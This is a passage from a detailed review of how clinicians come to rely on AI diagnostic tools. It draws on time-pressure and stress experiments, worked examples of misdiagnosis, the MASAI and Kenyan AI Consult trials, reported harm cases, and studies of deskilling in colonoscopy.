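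The review's figure could be true if it means that more than 30% of the 28 participants reversed at least one right estimate. That would be nine or more people, and nine people could have made the 19 reversals under the time limit, but neither paper reports how many people made them. A reader could also take the review to mean that these participants usually gave in to wrong advice, or that the time limit caused the reversals, when there were just as many without it. The 7% is the figure to use, with its denominator.

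### Time limits outside medicine

Swaroop (2023) notes that earlier studies in which AI recommendations increased overreliance did not impose explicit time pressure, and calls the effect of time pressure an open question. Studies that imposed time limits on people using automation have produced conflicting results.

Some studies found that time pressure increased dependence. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Rice and Keller reported in 2009 that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. People under time pressure tended to follow it and did as well as the aid or better. Time pressure thus corrected a tendency to trust the aid too little, but the same shift would have worsened their performance with an unreliable aid.

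Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions with the help of an automated planner. Participants used the planner more often when time was short, but their approach to solving the problem did not change significantly. More frequent use also doesn't by itself show that they checked the planner's answers less.

*Stuck on Suggestions* cites an experiment in Rieger and Manzey's *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2020) as evidence of less dependence under time pressure. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid gave its advice before they looked, the shorter limit worsened performance with or without the aid. When the advice came after they had looked, the shorter limit worsened performance only without the aid. The abstract doesn't report that people relied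 on the aid less when hurried. It does report that people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, as in Rice and Keller's unhurried condition, so they didn't make full use of good advice even under a time limit.

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, studied people managing uninhabited vehicles. They write that time pressure can make people use automated advice less accurately and feel a heavier workload. People can become less accurate by accepting more bad advice or by rejecting more good advice, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show whether time pressure makes them rely too much on the tool. And if a time limit also makes the workload feel heavier, it is hard to separate the effects of time pressure from those of workload.

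These experiments differ in what people would have done with more time and in when the advice appeared. A time limit can increase reliance more among people who would otherwise ignore a good aid than among people who already follow it. These differences make it risky to apply any of the results to a doctor with a chatbot, who may have to spend scarce time getting the advice.

### Acute stress and fatigue

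McGuire and Bernkopf wanted to separate stress from time pressure. They randomly assigned 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, most of them on active military duty, to a standard stress test or a mild imitation of it. The test makes people feel judged and not in control. Afterward, the stressed group had more anxiety and higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

The participants then predicted the next number in a sequence. After each guess, they saw the choice of one of two AI partners and could change their answer. The researchers told them that both partners were right about 90% of the time, but one was actually right only 60% of the time. The researchers measured reliance as the share of disagreements in which the participant switched to the AI's choice.

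In McGuire and Bernkopf's experiment, stress had no detectable overall effect on reliance, although they had predicted an increase. It affected only men who didn't know they were earning money for correct answers, and those men relied less on the accurate partner when stressed. The researchers suggest that stress may have made it harder for them to notice how good that partner was. This finding comes from a subgroup of about 30 men, so it could be a fluke. If it is right, stress can make trust less well calibrated without making people more dependent.

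A number-guessing game played by soldiers and sailors is very different from work in a resuscitation room, and none of the experiments described here put clinicians under acute stress, tested them when they were tired, or varied how many cases they had to get through. Rosbach and colleagues say that their timer captures only the time-based part of clinical stress, and that in ordinary practice the pressure comes from the volume of specimens rather than a countdown on each one. The claim that stressed or exhausted clinicians depend more on AI is therefore inferred from theory and from other kinds of work. Clinicians' own expectations don't clearly support it either, since those surveyed by Darla and colleagues expected to trust AI less with critically ill patients, who are presumably among the most stressful to treat.

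A proper test would compare how much AI reduces checking in tired clinicians and in rested ones. Showing that tired clinicians check less when they use AI isn't enough, because they probably check less without it too. Suppose a rested doctor asks ten questions without a chatbot and eight with it, and the same doctor at the end of a night shift asks seven without it and five with it. The tired doctor with the chatbot asks half as many questions as the rested doctor without it, and the patient is at greater risk. But the chatbot reduces the number of questions by two whether the doctor is rested or tired, and fatigue accounts for the other three missing questions.

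## How an unchecked answer becomes a misdiagnosis

A doctor who asks five questions instead of ten does no harm that day if the AI tool is right. Even if the tool is wrong, a colleague, a test result or the course of the illness may reveal the error in time. AHRQ calls the clinician the "final filter" for AI output, but warns that people don't always review it well or consistently.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes how a weakness in an AI tool can injure a patient. The weakness affects the tool's output, which influences the clinician's response, which in turn changes the patient's tests or treatment. Most of the experiments described so far end with the clinician's response, so they recorded wrong answers rather than injuries to patients.

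### From wrong advice to the wrong treatment

In the invented case, the doctor accepts the chatbot's answer of pneumonia, prescribes antibiotics and doesn't order the CT scan. The clot in the woman's lung goes untreated, and another could travel there.

Someone could still catch the mistake. A colleague who examined her before she left might notice the calf, a nurse might measure a low oxygen level, or a phone call two days later might reveal she was getting worse.

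But the chatbot's answer can weaken these checks too. A colleague who hears "58-year-old with pneumonia" may check the choice of antibiotic but not the diagnosis. A blood test could show high inflammation, which fits a clot as well as pneumonia. Antibiotics take a day or two to work, so nobody would find it odd at first if she felt no better. The most useful checks bring in information that could contradict pneumonia, but someone has to think to look for it.

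### When the tool shows nothing

If the doctor had instead relied on software that warns of clots, and it had shown no warning, nobody would have written "clot excluded" in the notes, so a colleague reading them would have had no conclusion to question.

A mammogram on which the AI marks nothing can have the same effect. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) warns radiologists that such a scan may carry the highest risk of a missed cancer. A false alarm usually leads to more imaging or a biopsy, which can correct the error, though the woman goes through anxiety and an unnecessary procedure. No further tests follow a false all-clear, so unless a second reader spots the cancer, it may go unnoticed until she feels a lump or has her next mammogram, which in the UK's screening program is normally three years later.

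### When the record repeats the AI's answer

Suppose the woman with the clot goes to a hospital four days later, more breathless. The doctor there reads "pneumonia, started on antibiotics" in her record but can't tell from the note that the diagnosis came from a chatbot or that nobody asked about recent operations. The diagnosis looks like a colleague's considered opinion, so the doctor may conclude that the antibiotic has failed and prescribe a stronger one.

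The mistake is to count the same evidence twice. In the earlier calculation, the swollen calf brought the odds of a clot against pneumonia to 10/9, or a 53% chance if these are the only two possibilities. Now suppose the hospital doctor sees the calf but treats the recorded diagnosis as independent evidence, four times as likely to appear in the notes of a patient with pneumonia as in those of a patient with a clot:

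odds of a clot against pneumonia = (10/9) × (1/4) = 10/36

The chance of a clot falls to 22%. But the recorded diagnosis should not have changed the odds, because it was based on the cough, fever and X-ray, which the hospital doctor had already taken into account.

AI tools now write parts of the medical record. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* describes an LLM that has helped write discharge letters at a London hospital trust since August 2025 and is due for national use. These letters tell a patient's GP what the hospital found, so the GP may never see the notes they are based on.

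The patient watchdog Healthwatch England found that patients were often the ones who noticed mistakes by AI tools that transcribe consultations, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. Patients can correct these mistakes only if they see the record and understand it.

### One thousand invented patients

A tool can make clinicians more accurate overall and still cause misdiagnoses. In an invented example, clinicians see 1,000 patients and the tool is right about 900 of them. On those 900, clinicians are right 85% of the time alone and 97% with the tool. On the other 100, they are right 70% of the time alone and 40% with the tool.

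| Correct diagnoses | Tool right (900 patients) | Tool wrong (100 patients) | All 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 765 | 70 | 835 |
| Clinicians with the tool | 873 | 40 | 913 |
| Difference | +108 | −30 | +78 |

The tool adds 78 correct diagnoses, which is a large improvement. Yet clinicians misdiagnose 30 patients whom they would have diagnosed correctly without it.

How reliable does the tool have to be for the gains to cover the losses? Let r again be the chance that the tool is right. Clinicians gain 12 percentage points when it is right and lose 30 when it is wrong, so they break even when:

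0.12 × r = 0.30 × (1 − r)

r = 0.30 / (0.12 + 0.30) ≈ 0.71

With these figures, a tool that is right less than about 71% of the time makes clinicians less accurate than they would be alone. The threshold depends on how clinicians respond to the tool as well as on the tool itself. If their accuracy fell by only 10 points when the tool was wrong, they would break even with a tool that was right about 45% of the time.

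The overall figure can hide a group of patients who are worse off. Suppose 800 of the patients are ordinary cases, which the tool gets right 97% of the time, and 200 are unusual cases, which it gets right 62% of the time. It is still right about 900 patients in total, and if clinicians respond to it the same way in both groups, the net gain is still 78 correct diagnoses. But among the unusual cases, clinicians gain about 15 correct diagnoses and lose about 23. A hospital that looked only at the total would see no reason to stop using the tool for unusual cases.

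Counting diagnoses also treats every mistake as equally bad. The tool prevents 3.6 misdiagnoses for each one it causes (108/30). But even at 90% reliability, it could do more harm than good if most of the misdiagnoses it causes are missed clots and most of those it prevents are missed mild infections.

Some of the 108 gains probably come from the same deference as the 30 losses. Clinicians who became more willing to overrule the tool would also overrule it on some of the 900 patients it was right about. The total would reach 943 only if they could eliminate all the losses and keep all the gains.

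### The same calculation for missed cancers

In Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking study, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. If the AI caused the whole fall, readers using it miss 32 more cancers for every 100 that the AI misses.

Whether readers would find more or fewer cancers overall depends on how much the AI helps with those it does detect. If it detects a share s of all cancers, readers have to improve on those by g to make up for the loss:

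g = 0.32 × (1 − s) / s

If an AI detects 90% of cancers, readers' detection rate for those cancers would have to rise by 3.6 percentage points for them to find as many cancers overall as they would without AI. If it detects 80%, the rate would have to rise by 8 points. Readers who already find 95% of those cancers without AI can improve by only 5 points, so the less sensitive AI would make them miss more cancers overall.

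A second reader is the usual protection against a missed cancer, but protects less if both readers use the same AI. Suppose two people read each mammogram, and their chances of missing a cancer are independent. Of the cancers that the AI misses, both readers would miss about 8% if neither used the AI (0.29²), about 18% if one did (0.29 × 0.61), and about 37% if both did (0.61²). The true figures would probably be higher in all three cases, because readers tend to struggle with the same faint cancers.

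### When clinicians and AI fail on the same patients

A human check on an AI tool is most useful when the two make different mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical hospital that tests its clinicians and an LLM separately on the same 1,000 cases. The clinicians are wrong on 95 and the LLM on 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about seven cases (0.095 × 0.075 × 1,000), but in this example both are wrong on 15.

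When clinicians and the LLM tend to err on the same cases, clinicians are less accurate when the LLM is wrong. In this example, they are wrong on 9% of the cases the LLM gets right (80 of 925) and 20% of those it gets wrong (15 of 75). Even if they examined every case as carefully as they would alone, they would miss a fifth of the LLM's errors, about twice as many as if their errors were independent of the LLM's.

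The 1,000 invented patients include the same kind of overlap. Clinicians working alone misdiagnose 15% of the patients whom the tool gets right and 30% of those whom it gets wrong. The clinicians and the tool both misdiagnose 30 patients. If their errors were independent, that number would be about 17. Once clinicians can see the tool's answers, the number rises to 60. Both would have misdiagnosed half of these patients anyway, because some patients are hard for anyone to diagnose. Clinicians misdiagnose the other half because they follow the tool.

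Amoei and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI and doctors to make some of the same mistakes. In a 1986 software experiment, 27 independently written versions of a program failed together much more often than expected by chance. On mammograms, cancers that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI. LLMs learn from text written by people and may pick up the mental shortcuts that mislead doctors.

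Doctors' errors and LLMs' errors still overlap only partly. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of 2,133 vignettes in which doctors' errors differed from LLMs' errors more than different LLMs' errors differed from each other. A doctor may therefore be a better check on an LLM than a second LLM would be.

That advantage can shrink when the doctor and the LLM see each other's answers. In 58 cases from a randomized trial, the LLM's list included every diagnosis on the doctor's list 48% of the time when the LLM answered second, but 3% of the time when it answered first. A doctor who types in a diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may therefore get the same diagnosis back and mistake it for independent confirmation.

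The hospital in the example is hypothetical, and Amoei and colleagues know of no published study that has counted shared errors this way on a hospital's own cases. A thousand cases would also give only a rough estimate, since the 95% confidence interval around the 15 shared errors runs from about 9 to 25.

### Documented cases

Confirmed cases of harm are few, and none of those described here shows that a clinician checked less because of AI.

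In the best-known British case, a healthy London man in his mid-20s was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes. Nolan (2025), who saw the records, reports in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* that the man had recently been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. A summary in his record, generated by an AI tool called Annie, instead described chest pain and probable heart disease. It also falsely listed type 2 diabetes, along with drugs and doses, and gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

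Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the health service, told Nolan that a member of staff had spotted the mistake in the summary and begun correcting it, then got distracted and saved the original version. If his account is right, someone checked the summary and found the error, so this is not a case of diagnostic dependence. It does show how a false diagnosis can spread through a record, since the invitation presumably came from that record. A nurse caught the error the next day, at a blood test the man had already booked, by questioning the diagnosis and asking him whether he had diabetes. He was briefly worried but came to no physical harm.

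*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who had a negative result in January 2019 from HeartFlow, a system that assesses the heart's arteries. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a CT scan showed that the result had been a false negative. Doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterization, in which they pass a thin tube into the heart. The manufacturer, which reported the case to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), investigated and blamed one of its analysts rather than the software. The negative result may have discouraged doctors from ordering more tests, but the account doesn't establish this.

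Evidence from Kenya shows more directly how clinicians respond to wrong advice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 16 primary care clinics in which reviewers judged that an LLM had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of 1,469 consultations (7.8%). Of these recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the final notes. Clinicians evidently kept some out, but the figures don't show how many they would have written down without the LLM, or how many patients were harmed. A later trial in Kenya found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days.

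The FDA has received many more reports about AI devices, but they are hard to interpret. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, counts at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen concern heart monitors that allegedly failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic, the manufacturer, reviewed those sixteen and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal event and that no patient was harmed.

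The investigation also covers two lawsuits by patients who had strokes after sinus surgery. The suits are still in progress and concern a system for guiding surgical instruments, so they aren't evidence of misdiagnosis.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, of which 43 had a recall. The most common type of problem, reported for 12 of the 43, was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected. This category could include trusting a device too much, but it is far too broad to count as evidence of dependence.

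ECRI, an independent US patient safety organization, ranked AI in diagnosis first among its patient safety concerns for 2026, according to its *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access*. It also ranked the misuse of chatbots first among health technology hazards. The rankings are expert judgments about risk, not counts of injured patients, and are informed by incident reports, research and ECRI's own tests. In one example from ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, a chatbot answered a question from ECRI with advice that could have led to burns during surgery.

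### Why such cases are rarely recorded

There are few confirmed cases of misdiagnosis caused by dependence on an AI tool, but this is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because the systems for reporting harm would miss most of them.

The FDA's database was designed mainly to record device malfunctions, but a device can give a wrong answer without malfunctioning. Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool that estimates an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out not to have it. The tool may be working perfectly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If only 30 of 100 patients given that estimate had the disease, the estimate would clearly be wrong, but a doctor reporting one patient at a time couldn't see this. The database also doesn't track how human error and the AI interact, so it has no obvious place to record a doctor's failure to question a wrong answer.

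Reports about AI devices are often incomplete. Babic and colleagues examined 943 of them from 2010 to 2023. None stated where the event happened, and 73% didn't indicate whether the person reporting it was a health professional. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. The only two deaths reported were apparently unrelated to the device. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those it examined, had any reported adverse event. The rest may be safe, or nobody may have reported the harm they caused.

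Chatbots are even less likely to appear in such a database, because ECRI notes that they aren't regulated as medical devices.

Before anyone can report a case, someone has to realize that a tool contributed to it. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for reviewing such reports, lists reasons harm from medical devices of all kinds goes unreported: staff don't connect the harm with the device, don't know how to report it, or work where reporting is unusual. ECRI's list of patient safety concerns includes the failure to recognize and report harm, and a culture of blame that discourages staff from speaking up. A doctor who reports a misdiagnosis caused by dependence has to admit skipping a check.

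Even if the doctor in the invented case learned of the clot, the woman's notes would contain the diagnosis and the prescription. They wouldn't show that he had left a question unasked, and they might not mention the chatbot. ECRI's *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* recommends documenting when AI informs a diagnosis, which would at least let an investigator know that a tool was involved.

An investigator would still struggle to establish that the tool caused a particular misdiagnosis. Of the 100 hypothetical patients the tool misdiagnoses, clinicians using it misdiagnose 60, and they would have misdiagnosed 30 without it. Even with a perfect record of all 60 cases, the investigator could not tell which patients the clinicians would have diagnosed correctly without the tool.

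## Benefits, harms and the effect of long use

Clinicians who check less because they have an AI tool may still get more diagnoses right, if the tool is good enough. Most of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed reported benefits when clinicians worked with AI, but usually measured short-term performance on a task, not what happened to patients. Two large trials from 2026 did follow patients.

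### A screening trial with fewer human readings

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the main results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

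| Measure | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening doesn't find and that are diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. The difference in their rate could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI was unlikely to raise the rate by 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set.

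The AI group had higher sensitivity but only slightly fewer interval cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Sensitivity is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers combined that screening found, so the radiologists must have found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without. That is 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Unless the AI group happened to have more cancers to begin with, most of the other 65 would have stayed hidden for at least two years without AI. Finding them early may save some of these women, while others may have had treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed them.

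MASAI is good evidence that less human checking can go together with better diagnosis, because the trial deliberately gave some mammograms one human reading instead of two. The trial doesn't show how carefully each radiologist looked or what happened to the cancers that the AI missed.

### How the gain can hide a loss

Suppose the AI detects 90 of every 100 cancers. The totals in this table match the trial's sensitivities, but the split between the columns is invented.

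| Cancers found | AI detects (90) | AI misses (10) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 68.8 | 5 | 73.8 |
| With AI | 77.5 | 3 | 80.5 |

Here, radiologists with AI find two fewer of the ten cancers that the AI misses, a relative fall of 40%, but overall sensitivity still rises by 6.7 points. The trial's results are equally compatible with no loss on those ten. Researchers could tell the difference by mixing mammograms that the AI had wrongly passed as clear with mammograms from healthy women, and comparing how many of the cancers radiologists find with and without the AI's output. Taib and colleagues did something close to this on a small scale.

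The size of the gain also depends on who uses the tool. Pesapane describes another study from July 2026 in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. He also warns against assuming that such gains will last outside trials. US clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of software, called computer-aided detection, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the assumed benefit.

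### Better diagnoses, but no clear benefit to patients

The other large trial tested an LLM tool, AI Consult, in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who see patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool. AI Consult used GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the consultation and give advice without being asked.

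Reviewers checked the notes from 2,000 consultations, and the odds that they found the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool. That would raise an approval rate of 70%, for example, to about 80%. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The groups saw patients at different clinics in very unequal numbers. After adjusting for this and for differences between officers, the researchers estimated that there were five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

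These results are compatible because about 98% of patients in each group avoided treatment failure, so a better diagnosis rarely had a chance to make a difference within two weeks. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

The diagnoses may also have improved less than the reviewers' ratings suggest, because a diagnosis can fit the notes and still be wrong. A reviewer who read the notes on the woman in the invented case would probably rate pneumonia as an appropriate diagnosis.

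Still, the officers in Kenya showed little sign of depending on the tool. Their median consultation took 11 minutes with or without it. In one case, the tool, AI Consult, led a clinician to gather more information. It prompted Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, to do an extra examination of an infant, and she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says she would have missed it "on any other day" (Michigan Public, 2026).

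If anything, the officers seem to have trusted the tool too little. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which AI Consult showed when something in the notes looked wrong or harmful. The panel rated 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers fully followed only 195 and ignored 232. It judged the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 634 of these, the panel had rated the advice as safe and appropriate, so the officers had presumably ignored or only partly followed good advice in most of those. However, the review covered only cases with a red alert, so it can't show how often officers took the absence of one as reassurance when their diagnosis was wrong.

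### Clinicians with AI and AI alone

Both trials compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who didn't. Neither tested whether the AI would have done better without the clinicians.

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, which found that clinicians generally performed better with AI. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* puts the gain at seven percentage points over clinicians alone, but also reports that fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams beat both the clinicians and the AI working separately, and that some did worse.

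The earlier example of 1,000 invented patients shows how easily clinicians using a tool can end up less accurate than the tool alone. The tool alone was right about 900 patients. The clinicians using it were right about 913, because they corrected 40 of its wrong answers but rejected 27 (3%) of its correct ones. If they had rejected 5% of its correct answers (45) and still corrected 40 wrong ones, they would have been right about 895 patients, five fewer than the tool alone. This risk grows as tools become more accurate, because there are more correct answers to reject and fewer errors to correct.

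A meta-analysis of 106 experiments across many kinds of task, summarized by epocrates, found that working with AI improved results when people were better than the model and made them worse when the model was better. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with an LLM did not always beat the LLM alone, but it describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

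Human–AI teams might do better with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzed 74 studies from a meta-analysis in which teams did no better, on average, than their better member working alone. It argues that this result is too pessimistic because the experiments paid too little attention to how people learn to work with AI.

### The case for deferring

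If a tool is more accurate than the clinician, and the clinician can't tell when it is wrong, the best policy is to follow it every time. In the invented example, there are 205 patients for whom only the tool or only the clinicians, working alone, would be right. The tool is right for 135 of them and the clinicians for 70. A clinician who disagrees with the tool and knows nothing else about the case should therefore follow the tool, which is almost twice as likely to be right. From this point of view, doctors who stop questioning a good tool are helping their patients, and insisting on independent judgment would harm some of them.

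Some of the best recent evidence for this argument comes from a study by Peter Brodeur and colleagues, published in *Science* in April 2026. They tested a preview version of OpenAI's o1, already an old model by then, on real emergency department cases. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), the model was compared with two experienced physicians and had only the limited information available at the time.

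In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Jakob Kather and colleagues evaluated MIRA, an AI system that orders tests and questions a simulated patient before it reaches a diagnosis. They report that MIRA's diagnosis matched the hospital's discharge diagnosis in 88.9% of 574 cases covering eight diseases. On 311 cases that physicians also diagnosed, MIRA was right 87.8% of the time and the physicians 78.1%, according to Hindustan Times. MIRA's accuracy ranged from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia.

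### Who gathered the information

The main reply to this argument is that much of the diagnostic work had been done before the test began. Smithsonian Magazine notes that o1 worked from written documentation alone. Before it received a case, somebody had questioned the patient and decided which answers to write down. The physicians in the comparison also worked from the records, so they had no unfair advantage, but the test covered only the later steps of diagnosis, whereas the doctor in the invented case failed at the first step, gathering information.

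MIRA partly answers this objection because it chooses its own questions and tests. But according to Nature Asia, the simulated patient's replies matched histories documented in clinical notes. If the original clinician never asked about a knee operation, the notes wouldn't mention one, and questioning the simulated patient wouldn't reveal it. Kather and colleagues acknowledge that the notes may omit some of the context at the time of the visit.

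A tool's accuracy therefore depends partly on how well clinicians gather information for it. Suppose a tool is right 88% of the time with a full history and 70% with a thin one, while a doctor who takes a full history is right 78% of the time alone. Deferring to the tool raises accuracy by ten percentage points if the doctor still takes a full history. If the doctor stops taking a full history because the tool is so good, accuracy falls to 70%, eight points below the doctor's accuracy alone. The tool's higher accuracy with a full history is a reason to accept its conclusion, but not to skip the history or the examination.

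A good decision also requires more than the right diagnosis. Brodeur told eWeek, in *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, that a model could name the right disease and still suggest unnecessary tests that expose the patient to harm. The *Science* paper calls for trials in real care. Alfonso Valencia, a computational biologist, told Science Media Centre Spain in *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) that MIRA was a research development rather than a system in use in hospitals.

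Doctors' and AI tools' diagnoses can also be combined, instead of trusting the doctor alone or following the tool every time. ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 2,100 cases in which combined diagnoses from physicians and LLMs were better than those from either alone, because the two made different mistakes.

### Whether skill fades with long use

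Deferring to a good tool could also do harm over time if clinicians lose the skill to catch its errors. If years of deferring halved a clinician's chance of finding an error, each check would be half as useful, and the clinician would have even less reason to check.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths inside the bowel. Some, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around suspected growths on the live video. In *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, doctors found at least one adenoma in 29.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 27.3% without it. The extra adenomas were mostly tiny, and doctors found no more of the advanced ones.

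*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centers that had introduced such software. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

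In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
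|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but neither group's unaided detection changed significantly from the first phase to the last.

Almost none of the rise in the inexperienced doctors' detection rate in the last phase came from doctors getting better, so it is weak evidence that they learned from the AI. Three of the four doctors with the lowest rates at the start performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in that phase, so the other doctors' results counted for more. This change alone would have raised the group's rate to about 35.8%, even if every doctor had kept the same detection rate as before AI.

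### Why the two studies may not disagree

A change in the mix of patients can look like a change in doctors' skill. In the first two phases of the Norwegian study, doctors found a larger polyp in 56% of patients being monitored after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. If 15 in every 100 patients shifted from the first group to the second, the overall rate would fall by about six percentage points (0.15 × 40), as much as it did in Poland, even if every doctor was as skilled as before.

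Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for other factors, so a simple shift of this kind may not explain it. But they didn't assign patients to the two periods at random, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season or a longer trend could have played a part.

In the Norwegian study, every doctor went through the phases in the same order. The inexperienced doctors did their last-phase colonoscopies an average of about 17 months after their first-phase ones, so ordinary practice could have made up for some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection didn't decline after AI was introduced.

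Another difference between the two studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they performed the unaided colonoscopies, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor who has seen AI boxes all morning may wait for one in the afternoon out of habit, then lose the habit after a few weeks without them. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary in this way. If so, it wouldn't be deskilling in the sense of a lasting loss of skill.

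Yet the figures are also compatible with a small, lasting loss in both countries. After adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma in Poland were 31% lower (95% confidence interval 11% to 47% lower). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a larger polyp were 7% lower after AI (interval 24% lower to 12% higher). A true 15% reduction in the odds falls within both intervals. It would lower a detection rate of 28% by about three points, which matters for patients but is hard to detect in a study of this size. This comparison is rough because the Polish study counted adenomas of any size and the Norwegian one counted only larger polyps.

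### What doctors do while the tool is on

Neither study measured diagnostic dependence, because both tested doctors' skill while the AI was switched off. A doctor who relied entirely on the AI's boxes when they were available, but searched as carefully as ever without them, would show no loss of skill in either study.

The Norwegian study does report detection while doctors used AI, but gains can't be separated from losses in the total. The experienced doctors found slightly fewer of the larger polyps with AI than before it, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI may not have changed how they searched, or they may have found some polyps because the AI marked them with a box and missed others that it left unmarked. Both groups took longer per examination in the AI phase, so they probably weren't rushing, although the time records were incomplete.

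Pedersen and colleagues mention an experiment by Troya and colleagues that comes closer to measuring dependence. Doctors' eyes traveled a shorter distance when they used the software. As with mammograms, a narrower search isn't necessarily worse. A better test would use recordings with polyps that the AI had missed and compare how many doctors notice with the AI on and off.

### Trainees who never learn the skill

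Trainees who work with AI from the start may never acquire the skills that experienced doctors could lose. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call this upskilling inhibition. If the tool always supplies the answer, trainees get less practice at working through difficult cases. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, mentions the term "never-skilling" for the most serious form. The worry is plausible, but Natali and colleagues found little conclusive evidence for it. Most of the literature they reviewed on the loss of skills consists of interviews, reviews and opinion pieces.

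Even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so they had already learned the basics without AI. Their unaided detection rate was almost the same in the first and last phases, after adjusting for differences between doctors and patients, despite many months of extra practice. This may be a warning that the AI took the place of practice that would have made them better. Or they may already have stopped improving, since Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rate leveled off after 300 colonoscopies. A comparison group that trained over the same period without AI could have shown which explanation was right.

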